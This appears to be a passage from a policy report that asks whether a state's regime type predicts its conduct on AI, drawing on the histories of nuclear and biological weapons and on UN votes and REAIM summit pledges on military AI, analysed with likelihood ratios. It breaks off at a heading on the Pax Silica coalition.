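Autocracy does not by itself determine how a government approaches AI. China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are closed autocracies, and Russia is an electoral autocracy. All four suppress political opposition, but they differ in what they build, what rules they have and whether they pay any attention to frontier risks.

Russia's slow pace in AI is poor evidence of restraint, because the country has had little frontier progress to hold back. Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia has not come close to leading. Its best-known models come from Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and the internet company Yandex. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, sanctions have cut off Russia's supply of chips and many programmers have emigrated. The government's 2019 strategy, revised in 2024, is largely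 about catching up. A 2020 law lets companies test new technologies under looser rules, and the main ethics code, from 2021, is voluntary. A centre for trusted AI at the Russian Academy of Sciences works mostly on protecting models and their software from attack.

The Emirates have moved much faster, with American help. They appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017. A state institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in 2023, which was then one of the most capable open-weight models. The Abu Dhabi company G42 is building a data centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, where OpenAI is to be a major customer. The national AI charter of 2024 endorses human oversight but has no legal force.

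G42 is also the only company from an autocracy on METR's 2025 list of developers with frontier safety frameworks. Its framework sets thresholds for models that could help with biological threats or cyberattacks and describes the protections required at each threshold. The company's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and the national security adviser, so G42's promises are closer to state promises than an American company's would be. But nobody outside the ruling family is in a good position to enforce them.

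Saudi Arabia started later and has relied more on buying computing power. In May 2025 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, an AI company that he chairs and the country's sovereign wealth fund owns. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, founded in 2019, promotes AI and writes the rules for it. Its 2023 ethics principles are voluntary. The kingdom also hosts an international centre for AI ethics in Riyadh, which works more on ethics and research than on testing frontier models.

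| Country | Development | Main AI rules | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Several laboratories near the frontier | Binding on content and labels; guidance on loss of control | National framework since 2024; few published test results |
| Russia | Domestic models, short of chips | Voluntary ethics code; looser rules for trials | Research on making systems secure |
| United Arab Emirates | Open-weight models; very large data centres | Non-binding charter | G42's frontier safety framework |
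| Saudi Arabia | State-owned AI company, imported chips | Voluntary ethics principles | Ethics centre in Riyadh |

China has the heaviest regulation, but among countries with serious AI developers it has the weakest record of publishing safety frameworks. The Emirates have almost no binding rules, but a company there has a detailed framework. China, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates all signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration on AI risk, and Russia did not. These countries' records on repression would not have helped an outsider guess any of this.

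Dependence on the United States explains part of the difference. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 and Humain, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Gulf rulers therefore have a reason to appear careful to Washington that Chinese and Russian rulers lack. The Emirates have since joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains. Gulf precautions may last only as long as the need for chips, but until then American officials can ask for data-centre records from Abu Dhabi and Riyadh that they cannot get from Beijing or Moscow.

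## Regime type and restraint on nuclear and biological weapons

Nobody can yet check a prediction about how a government will handle the most advanced AI. But researchers can test whether regime type predicted how governments handled nuclear and biological weapons, because historians now know what most of them did. This record is mainly relevant to whether a state intends to use AI militarily and whether it intends to keep agreements about AI.

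### Which governments seek the bomb

Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, compared many possible causes of having a nuclear weapons programme and of having a finished weapon. Security threats and technical capacity best explained which states began programmes. Democracy made a negligible difference, as in most other statistical studies of the time.

This may be because democracy can encourage weapons programmes as well as restrain them. Citizens' campaigns seem to have restrained programmes in Japan and parts of Europe, but the bomb has been very popular in France, India and Pakistan, and politicians there could win votes by supporting it.

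Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argued that studies got this result because they put all autocracies in one group. They expected personalist regimes, where nobody can check the leader, to behave differently from the rest. An earlier draft (Way and Weeks, 2012) gives detailed results for 188 countries between 1946 and 2009. It measures personalism with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces and whether high office depends on the leader's favour. By this measure, Stalin and Mao were personalist rulers, but Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin were not.

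Scholars disagree about what counts as a weapons programme, so Way and Weeks ran every test twice, once with the programme dates that Sonali Singh and Way compiled and once with Jo and Gartzke's. The tests in the last two rows of the table control for land borders, military resources and income per head, and leave out countries with economies too small for a programme.

| Result | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
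|---|---|---|
| Share of years with a programme, personalist regimes | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| Share of years with a programme, all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of having a programme, personalist regimes relative to others | 5.0 times | 6.1 times |
| Risk of starting a programme in a given year, personalist regimes relative to others | 3.0 times | 3.2 times |

The other autocracies looked much more like democracies. In a separate test, their estimated odds of having a programme were 1.5 to 1.9 times those of a democracy, a difference that could be due to chance.

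Way and Weeks think personalist rulers have stronger motives to seek nuclear weapons and fewer obstacles to doing so. Such a ruler fears foreign intervention, but also fears that the generals of a competent army might stage a coup. A nuclear programme deters foreigners and gives the new power to scientists, who are less likely than generals to overthrow the ruler. The ruler can also make the population bear the hardship. North Korea kept funding its programme in the 1990s while large numbers of its people starved. Part of this reasoning could apply to AI, since a ruler who distrusts soldiers has an obvious use for drones and surveillance software.

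### How far to trust the finding

The result holds under many changes to the model, including the removal of North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Libya, but it depends on very few events. Singh and Way's dates contain only 17 programme starts and Jo and Gartzke's only 15, and four of the eight estimates for starting a programme are not significant at the usual 5% level. Personalist regimes are also slow to build weapons, which adds to their years of pursuit. Libya adds 33 years to the first row of the table, though it never got a bomb. The figures for starting a programme are therefore the safer guide to intentions.

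Other researchers doubt that statistics can settle the matter. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, discuss a 2016 study in which the political scientist Mark Bell tested 31 variables from earlier work and found that none consistently explained or predicted which states sought nuclear weapons. They add that a weak correlation can result from measuring a real cause badly. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that governments hide their programmes, so researchers are unsure when many programmes began and ended.

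Few countries have ever had a realistic chance of building a nuclear weapon, so most states without a programme weren't showing restraint. Way and Weeks mention Vanuatu and the Maldives as places that pose no real risk of building one. Of the ten states that Singh and Way list as having acquired nuclear weapons, five were democracies at the time (the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India) and three were personalist regimes (the Soviet Union, China and North Korea). Pakistan was under a military ruler, and in South Africa only a minority could vote for the government.

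Personalism is a useful warning sign, but even personalist regimes had no programme in at least 93% of years. Whether a coalition should treat personalist applicants differently depends on the stakes. If it needs to be 80% sure of an applicant, it would admit personalist and other regimes alike. If admitting an unsound member would do twenty times as much harm as admitting a sound one would do good, it would need to be 95% sure. On Singh and Way's dates, other regimes would still qualify, at 98%, but personalist ones would not.

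A rule based on V-Dem's four classes would miss this distinction, because they do not separate a party that can remove its leader from one that cannot. China has been a one-party state since 1949, but Way and Weeks's measure classes it as personalist under Mao and not under Jiang. Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* reports that researchers now class both China and Russia as personalist. If they are right, the reassuring results for stable single-party states no longer apply to China, the autocracy that matters most for frontier AI.

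The same division appears outside security policy. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) found that economic growth in institutionalised dictatorships was statistically indistinguishable from growth in democracies, while personalist regimes grew more slowly. That weaker performance may explain a pattern reported in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), that personalist rulers are more likely to seek nuclear weapons but less likely to get them. AI could weaken this safeguard, because a ruler whose own laboratories cannot develop a capable model can download an open-weight one.

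A leader's own history may matter as much as the regime. Arms Control Wonk (2015) describes a statistical model in which leaders who were once rebels are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. If Ukraine's president in 1994 had been a former rebel, the predicted chance of a programme would have been about four times as high, at 38%. *Who Pursues the Bomb?* (Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues, 2024) found that leaders who had studied in Western countries with nuclear weapons were more likely to seek nuclear weapons but less likely to seek chemical and biological ones. If the same trait can correlate with seeking one kind of weapon and not seeking another, a correlation from the nuclear record may not hold for AI.

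### The Manhattan Project

Way and Weeks's data start in 1946 and exclude each country once it has the bomb, so their main analysis leaves out the first nuclear programme, which was run by a democracy. The United States developed nuclear weapons in secret, dropped two on Japanese cities within a month of the first test, and is still the only state to have used them in war.

Rivalry with Germany best explains why the United States began work on the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build one. By the end of 1944 American investigators in Europe had learned that Germany was nowhere near doing so. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The project continued at full speed because the United States was still at war with Japan and had already spent most of the roughly $2 billion that the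 bomb would cost.

The outcome might have been the same without the secrecy. In a Gallup poll taken days after the bombings, 85% of Americans approved of them. The respondents had just heard that the war was ending, so the poll is weak evidence of what voters would have said a year earlier, but it gives no reason to think that they would have stopped the project. Van Buuren (2025) argues in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that the problem did not end with the war, because changes in nuclear strategy can limit how far weapons policy escapes democratic control but cannot prevent it.

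The project was also an alliance with Britain, and Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in 1944 that full cooperation would continue after Japan's defeat. But in 1946 Congress, few of whose members knew of the promise, banned the sharing of nuclear information with any other country. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. A coalition of democracies that pools secret AI work could have the same problem, because a legislature can't honour a promise it doesn't know about. The 1946 ban also makes the American access order of June 2026 look less like an aberration.

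### The American renunciation of biological weapons

Far fewer statistics exist for biological weapons, and those that exist need careful interpretation. Poor Toulabi argues in *The myth of the "poor man's atomic bomb"* that Western governments and experts long exaggerated how far chemical and biological weapons had spread, especially among poorer countries. Individual cases are better documented.

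In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and over the next few years the United States destroyed its stocks. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. This is probably the clearest example of a democracy giving up a whole class of weapon, and democratic scrutiny helped bring it about. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test. Journalists and members of Congress began asking what else the army was doing, and the new administration ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons.

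The review made it easy for Nixon to give up biological weapons. They act slowly and unpredictably, and the United States, with thousands of nuclear warheads, did not need them for deterrence. An American programme might also have shown poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon kept the country's chemical weapons, which the armed forces considered more useful. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes more generally that chemical and biological weapons were easier to give up because their strategic value was limited.

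Regime type explains this case better than rivalry or alliance does. Rivalry alone would have favoured keeping the weapons, and allies applied little pressure, though Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons the year before. But regime type explains why the government reviewed the programme better than it explains why the government gave up the weapons. Voters and journalists made the government carry out the review, and the government then gave up weapons it had little use for, whereas no leading government sees frontier AI as having little use.

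### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept its official texts. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid a huge expansion of Soviet weapons work. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted that it existed in 1992.

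Rivalry with the United States motivated the Soviet biological weapons program. The United States, a fairly open country, had truthfully announced that it was ending its own program and had opened its main biological weapons laboratory to cancer research, but many Soviet officials did not believe that it had really stopped.

Regime type helps explain why only one of the two superpowers, the Soviet Union, cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, which rivalry does not. The Soviet system made concealment possible, because no newspaper could investigate Sverdlovsk and no legislator could ask what Biopreparat made. The convention had no inspectors to make up for this lack of scrutiny.

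This is evidence that the line between democracy and autocracy matters, and it counts against worrying only about personalist rulers. The Soviet Union of the 1970s had a collective party leadership that had removed Khrushchev without difficulty. It was close to the kind of regime whose nuclear ambitions Way and Weeks found hard to distinguish from a democracy's, yet it committed the largest known breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Personalism may help predict which states want a dangerous weapon but be much less useful for predicting which will cheat on a treaty.

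### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. US officials said inspectors would be unlikely to catch a determined cheat and would put at risk both the trade secrets of American drug and biotechnology companies and the country's work on defences against biological weapons.

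The first objection was serious, because a laboratory can use much the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. The third objection looked worse that September, when the *New York Times* revealed secret American projects that included a test model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant built to show how easily terrorists could make germs. Officials called the work defensive and legal, but some arms control experts thought it came close to breaking the convention. Journalists exposed these projects within a few years, while the Soviet programme had stayed largely hidden for about fifteen years. Democracy made cheating harder to hide, but it did not make the government more willing to admit inspectors.

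Neither rivalry nor alliance explains the rejection well, since the United States had no equal in 2001 and its European allies wanted the protocol. Regime type doesn't explain it either. Those allies were also democracies, and the Senate had approved inspections of the American chemical industry four years earlier. One difference was that the main chemical manufacturers' association had supported the chemical treaty, while drug companies had deep reservations about the biological one. A change of president also mattered. For an AI agreement with inspections, a partner may learn more from what the leading companies want than from the type of regime.

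### South Africa's disarmament

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. President F. W. de Klerk ordered its six bombs destroyed in 1990, the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs in 1993. South Africa disarmed before it became a democracy in 1994, when the black majority first voted in a national election.

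The end of a rivalry best explains South Africa's disarmament. The country had feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa, but in December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, and the Cold War was ending. South Africa had no protecting ally to insist on disarmament. De Klerk also wanted to end his country's economic isolation, which fits Solingen and Malnight's view that governments since the 1970s have tended to give up the bomb when they embraced the world economy. Some historians suspect that he did not want a black government to inherit the weapons. In that case the prospect of democracy contributed to disarmament, but not in the way that advocates of a democratic coalition have in mind.

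The same government showed less restraint with biological weapons. It had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975, but its secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, continued after it had dismantled its nuclear weapons. An outsider would have been wrong to take the nuclear decision as proof of general good intentions.

Alliance best explains the cases of South Korea and Taiwan. By Singh and Way's dates, South Korea pursued the bomb from 1970 to 1978 and Taiwan from 1967 to 1977. Both were autocracies that relied on the United States for their defence, and both stopped largely because Washington threatened to reduce its support. American control over chips gives Washington similar influence in the Gulf. But South Korea had started its programme when the United States began withdrawing troops, so doubts about an ally's reliability can also lead a state to seek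 the bomb.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments decided to build nuclear weapons and owned them, and the proliferation studies measure that decision. Private companies develop most frontier AI, so a state can end up with a dangerous system that its government never decided to build. For AI, a closer equivalent to that decision would be how tightly a government supervises its companies, and neither democracies nor autocracies have a uniform record on that.

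AI is also worth far more outside the armed forces than these weapons are. Nuclear bombs have no commercial market, so South Africa lost no exports by dismantling six of them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that economic and military competition would each keep AI development going even if states overcame the other. Restraint on AI would therefore require any kind of regime to give up more than states did in any of these cases.

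Governments also have less time to respond to AI than they had with Libya's weapons programme, which they had decades to detect and bargain over. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the system for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons still has significant gaps after decades of work, and that the speed of AI progress requires a faster approach.

The most serious difference between nuclear weapons and AI is in what inspectors can verify. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains, but nothing comparable can yet show that an AI system is safe. Methods for reading a model's internal workings do not produce evidence that all experts would accept. Proving what software a computer has run is possible in principle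 but slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a 2024 cryptographic method that took 803 seconds to prove a single use of a fairly small language model.

AI hardware is easier to monitor than software. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to track advanced chips much as inspectors track uranium and plutonium. It cites a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks that with enough preparation, verification could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expects large AI data centres to be fairly simple to verify, because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. On this view, inspectors under an AI treaty could check how much computing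 power a state uses, even if they couldn't check what the software does.

That would be enough for a limit on large training runs, but it would be less useful once a model exists. In South Africa, IAEA inspectors could compare the remaining uranium with the plants' production records. But a state that promised to delete a dangerous model could wipe every machine in front of inspectors and still keep a copy on a few hard drives.

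## Votes and pledges on military AI compared by regime type

Nearly all governments vote at the United Nations, including the large majority that will never build a nuclear weapon or a frontier model. Their votes on military AI, and the pledges some have made at international summits, can be used to directly measure how well regime type predicts one AI intention, military use. In most of these cases, democracies supported limits slightly more often than autocracies. In the UN votes, though, the United States was more opposed to limits than China.

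### Three votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly adopted three resolutions on military AI on December 1, 2025. The table draws on the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

| | Autonomous weapons (80/57) | AI in the military domain (80/58) | AI in nuclear command (80/23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes–no–abstain | 164–6–7 | 167–5–5 | 118–9–44 |
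| Voted no | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Abstained | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia | 44 states, including China, India and Pakistan |
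| China | Abstained | Almost certainly yes | Abstained |

Two of the entries for China are inferences. China probably voted for 80/58, since it was not among the noes or abstentions and it took part in the other two votes that day. On nuclear command, the UN summary names only the states that voted no, and China, India and Pakistan are not among them. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that every nuclear-armed state either voted no or abstained, so these three must have abstained.

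The first two resolutions commit states to very little. Resolution 80/57 encourages more discussion of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. It also calls on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". It does not ban any weapon or open the negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots was disappointed that the resolution did not even require another round of consultations (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). Resolution 80/58 arranges informal talks in Geneva.

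The United States had voted for a similar text on military AI in 2024. It explained the change by saying that the resolution could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). This objection concerns who would make the rules and leaves open how far the United States would limit its own weapons.

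The nuclear resolution, printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), more bluntly demands human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. All four nuclear-armed democracies (the United States, Britain, France and Israel) voted no, while three of the five nuclear-armed autocracies abstained. Yet the United States, Britain and France had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. The refusal of the American, British, French and Chinese governments to support the resolution is therefore poor evidence that any of them wants to hand these decisions to AI. RSIS suggests that nuclear-armed states do not want others to set conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

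### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit has produced a voluntary document for states to endorse.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

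The A Coruña document contains 20 principles. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), they include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". That condition lets a government withhold almost any of this information. The document omits three of the five main recommendations from the summits' own expert commission, including a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

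Only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed it at first. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Delegates also blamed the low number on tensions between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do.

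### Sorting the states by regime type

Nord and colleagues assign a V-Dem class to 172 of the 193 UN members, 85 of them democracies and 87 autocracies. The remaining 21 are mostly very small states. For the vote on autonomous weapons, the table lists states that voted no or abstained as objecting. The other column includes states that voted yes and a few that were absent.

| Autonomous weapons | Did not object | Objected | Total |
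|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| Autocracies | 78 | 9 | 87 |
| Total | 159 | 13 | 172 |

If not objecting counts as restraint, democracies make up 81/159 = 0.509 of the restrained states and 4/13 = 0.308 of the unrestrained ones. The likelihood ratio, which measures how far learning that a state is a democracy should raise the odds that it is restrained, is therefore

0.509 / 0.308 ≈ 1.7.

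The sixteen UN members that did not vote make little difference. Removing them would give a ratio between 1.5 and 1.8, whatever their regimes.

The table below applies the same calculation to the other resolutions and the A Coruña pledge. The A Coruña count uses the Spanish foreign ministry's later list of 45 endorsers, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), and treats endorsement as restraint. The nuclear row counts only votes against as objections.

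| Vote or pledge | Democracies: restrained / not | Autocracies: restrained / not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 81 / 4 | 78 / 9 | 1.7 |
| AI in the military domain | 82 / 3 | 80 / 7 | 1.7 |
| AI in nuclear command | 80 / 5 | 83 / 4 | 0.9 |
| A Coruña pledge | 36 / 49 | 9 / 78 | 2.1 |

These ratios are close to the 1.5 in the earlier hypothetical of a democracies-only coalition. A ratio of 1.7 changes an observer's estimate little when almost all states behave the same way. An observer who knew nothing about a state would have put the chance that it did not object to the resolution on autonomous weapons at 92%. Learning that it was a democracy would have raised this to 95%, and learning that it was an autocracy would have lowered it to 90%. Regime type was more useful for A Coruña, where 42% of democracies and 10% of autocracies endorsed the document.

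In the vote on nuclear command, being a democracy was a very slight sign of less restraint. Counting abstentions as objections could strengthen that result. If 30 of the 44 abstainers were democracies and the other 14 autocracies, the ratio would fall to about 0.6.

V-Dem's four classes are more informative than the division into two. The next table gives the share of UN members in each class that objected to each resolution or endorsed the A Coruña document.

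| V-Dem class (UN members) | Objected: autonomous weapons | Objected: military AI | Voted no: nuclear command | Endorsed: A Coruña |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy (30) | 0% | 0% | 3% | 70% |
| Electoral democracy (55) | 7% | 5% | 7% | 27% |
| Electoral autocracy (54) | 9% | 7% | 6% | 15% |
| Closed autocracy (33) | 12% | 9% | 3% | 3% |

Except on the nuclear vote, support for limits rises steadily with a state's level of democracy, and the largest gap on A Coruña is between liberal and electoral democracies. This is the best evidence in the voting record for using regime type as a signal, and it favours a narrow definition of democracy. But the clean record of liberal democracies on the first two resolutions depends on the date used to classify the United States. V-Dem's latest published data on the day of the votes still classified it as a liberal democracy.

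The ratios also depend on a handful of states. Argentina voted yes on autonomous weapons in 2024 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024) but abstained in 2025. If it had voted yes again, the 2025 ratio would have been 2.1 instead of 1.7. Counting only noes would have reduced that ratio to 1.5, and the ratio for the resolution on AI in the military domain to 1.2.

### States with advanced military AI

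Most of these states could not deploy advanced autonomous weapons soon, so they give up nothing by supporting limits, while states that have the capability may have much to give up.

There is no agreed list of such states, but a reasonable one has six democracies (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Israel and South Korea) and four autocracies (China, Russia, India and Türkiye). The table shows the same calculation for these ten.

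| Vote or pledge | Democracies: restrained / not | Autocracies: restrained / not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 4 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 2.0 |
| AI in the military domain | 4 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 0.9 |
| AI in nuclear command | 2 / 4 | 3 / 1 | 0.5 |
| A Coruña pledge | 4 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 2.0 |

For autonomous weapons, democracies make up 80% of the restrained states and 40% of the others, a ratio of 2.0. Their advantage disappears on the wider question of military AI and reverses on nuclear command. These figures are very sensitive to individual states. Adding Ukraine, an electoral autocracy with extensive experience of AI-guided drones, would lower both ratios of 2.0 to 1.7. If Türkiye had voted yes on autonomous weapons instead of abstaining, that ratio would have been 1.3.

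Capability predicted objections to the resolution on autonomous weapons much better than regime type did. Five of the ten states on the capability list objected, compared with eight of the other 162. Learning that a state was on the list should have divided the odds of its support by about 12, compared with only 1.4 for learning that it was an autocracy.

The sponsors of resolution 80/57 fit this explanation. Stop Killer Robots lists Austria and 30 other states as sponsors, including Cuba, Kazakhstan and Venezuela. Among the UN members that V-Dem classifies, 24% of democracies and 7% of autocracies sponsored the resolution. This suggests that democracies were more willing to put diplomatic effort into it, but none of the ten states with advanced military AI sponsored it.

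The A Coruña summit fits less well, since half of the ten endorsed its document but only a quarter of the others did. Less capable states may have had less interest in attending a summit on military AI. The endorsement rates for whole regime classes also partly reflect attendance. Assuming all the endorsers attended, the likelihood ratio among the 85 states present would be 1.3 if 60 of them were democracies and 2.3 if 50 were.

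### What a vote costs

A General Assembly resolution does not bind the states that vote for it, so a government's yes vote should reveal little about its intentions. A government that plans to deploy autonomous weapons can vote yes as easily as one that doesn't. Ukraine endorsed the A Coruña principles while using AI-guided drones against Russia. This may be consistent with the principles, but it shows that they rule out little military use.

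A no vote is somewhat more informative because it attracts criticism, but a state may cast one because it objects to a single sentence. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records separate votes on 11 paragraphs of the autonomous weapons resolution, requested by the United States, Iran and Russia. No state voted against five of those paragraphs. On nuclear command, Russia and three democracies (the United States, Britain and France) requested the votes.

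The American "no" votes were also part of a wider pattern. At the same meeting in December 2025, only the United States and Israel voted against a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space. In October 2026, the United States alone opposed a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, which passed a UN committee by 178 votes to 1. 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), a Japanese news report, notes that states had adopted this resolution without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025. Because the United States rejects so many disarmament texts, its votes reveal more about its attitude to the UN than about its plans for AI.

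Participation in negotiations is better evidence, since an agreed text could eventually become binding. According to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028 but left open whether the rules would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. After an earlier round in September, the head of Stop Killer Robots accused the same two countries and their allies of trying to weaken the text (The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). In both rounds, the United States, an electoral democracy, was on the same side as Russia, an electoral autocracy.

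The other votes of autumn 2026 have not changed the overall pattern. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports about as much support as in the two previous years. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) recorded 166 votes in favour and three against that year. Changes in which states object are more informative than the total, which has barely moved, and the most important change is that the United States now objects.

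### Voting with allies

States often vote with their allies, so 172 votes provide fewer than 172 independent pieces of evidence. This is clearest in the A Coruña list. Of the 36 countries in NATO, the EU or both, 28 (78%) endorsed the document, compared with 17 (13%) of the other 136 UN members with a V-Dem class.

| | Democracies endorsing | Autocracies endorsing |
|---|---|---|
| NATO or EU members | 25 of 33 | 3 of 3 |
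| Other UN members | 11 of 52 | 6 of 84 |

All three autocracies in the first row, Albania, Hungary and Türkiye, endorsed the document. Outside NATO and the EU, 21% of democracies but only 7% of autocracies endorsed it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Regime type therefore kept most of its predictive value for this pledge, although NATO or EU membership was a much stronger predictor.

Fear of a neighbour may also matter. Five EU members did not endorse the document, and four of them (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) border Russia. Three of those four are liberal democracies. But Finland, which has the EU's longest border with Russia, did endorse it.

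Some objectors had little military AI of their own to protect. Burundi voted no on all three UN resolutions, and the Central African Republic, whose government relies on Russian fighters, joined Russia in opposing the nuclear one. Argentina moved away from its earlier support for limits on autonomous weapons in the same year that the United States began opposing UN texts on military AI. Argentina's president throughout this shift was Javier Milei, a close ally of Donald Trump. These votes may reflect whom a government wants to please more than what it would do with an autonomous weapon.

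Blocs also disagree over civilian AI. In November 2026 a UN committee passed a draft on AI governance over the objections of the United States and the European Union, with 79 states in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The dispute was over the UN's role. The EU has binding rules for frontier models and the United States does not, so their shared objection would be a poor guide to how carefully either regulates AI.

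### Two leading powers

For frontier AI, the most important comparison is between the United States, a democracy, and China, an autocracy. The United States voted no three times, while China abstained twice and almost certainly voted yes once. One country of each type is too small a sample to show that autocracies are more restrained than democracies, or the reverse.

The United States and China differ in many ways besides regime type. The United States is ahead in frontier AI and has dozens of treaty allies, while China is behind and has very few. Any of these differences would fit the votes as well as regime type does. A leading state may resist rules that could slow it down, while a state that is behind may welcome them. More votes by the same two countries would not show which difference matters, because all of them would be present every time.

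China's position is also ambiguous. Since 2018 it has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them, and it defines these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover few real systems. A government that was worried about these weapons could take this position, but so could one that wanted to constrain its rival while giving up little itself.

Russia is further behind in AI than China but voted no on all three resolutions, so being behind does not reliably make an autocracy favour limits. Britain and France are also behind, and they opposed only the nuclear resolution. But none of these three countries has as much to gain from military AI as the United States and China, so their votes are an unreliable guide to what either would do in the other's position.

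Changes over time are more revealing. China endorsed the document at The Hague but not the one in Seoul, and it was a closed autocracy both times, so its regime type cannot explain the difference. The United States turned against UN resolutions on military AI in 2025, the year in which V-Dem's measure of its democracy fell sharply. Both the votes and the decline came under a new administration that opposed international AI rules and, within a month of taking office, had refused to sign the Paris statement. The same president could have cast the same votes with Congress and the courts at full strength, so the timing does not establish that weaker democratic checks made the government less willing to accept limits.

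If China overtook the United States in military AI and then began voting no while the United States began asking for limits, their places in the race would explain their votes better than their political systems do. If both kept their current positions on limits after China took the lead, the case for regime type would be stronger, though a lasting difference in alliances or military strategy could produce the same result.

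## Who is admitted to AI coalitions, and which tests reveal more

The main AI coalition the United States has built does not select its members by regime type. The Trump administration launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals, energy and other AI inputs. It had 25 signatories by October 2026, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, an article from RUSI, a British defence research institute. They include the closed autocracies Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and the electoral autocracies India, Singapore and Kazakhstan. Canada, a democracy that CNAS and Cohen and Fontaine wanted in their coalitions, had still not joined after Pax Silica's June summit.

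### What Pax Silica selects for

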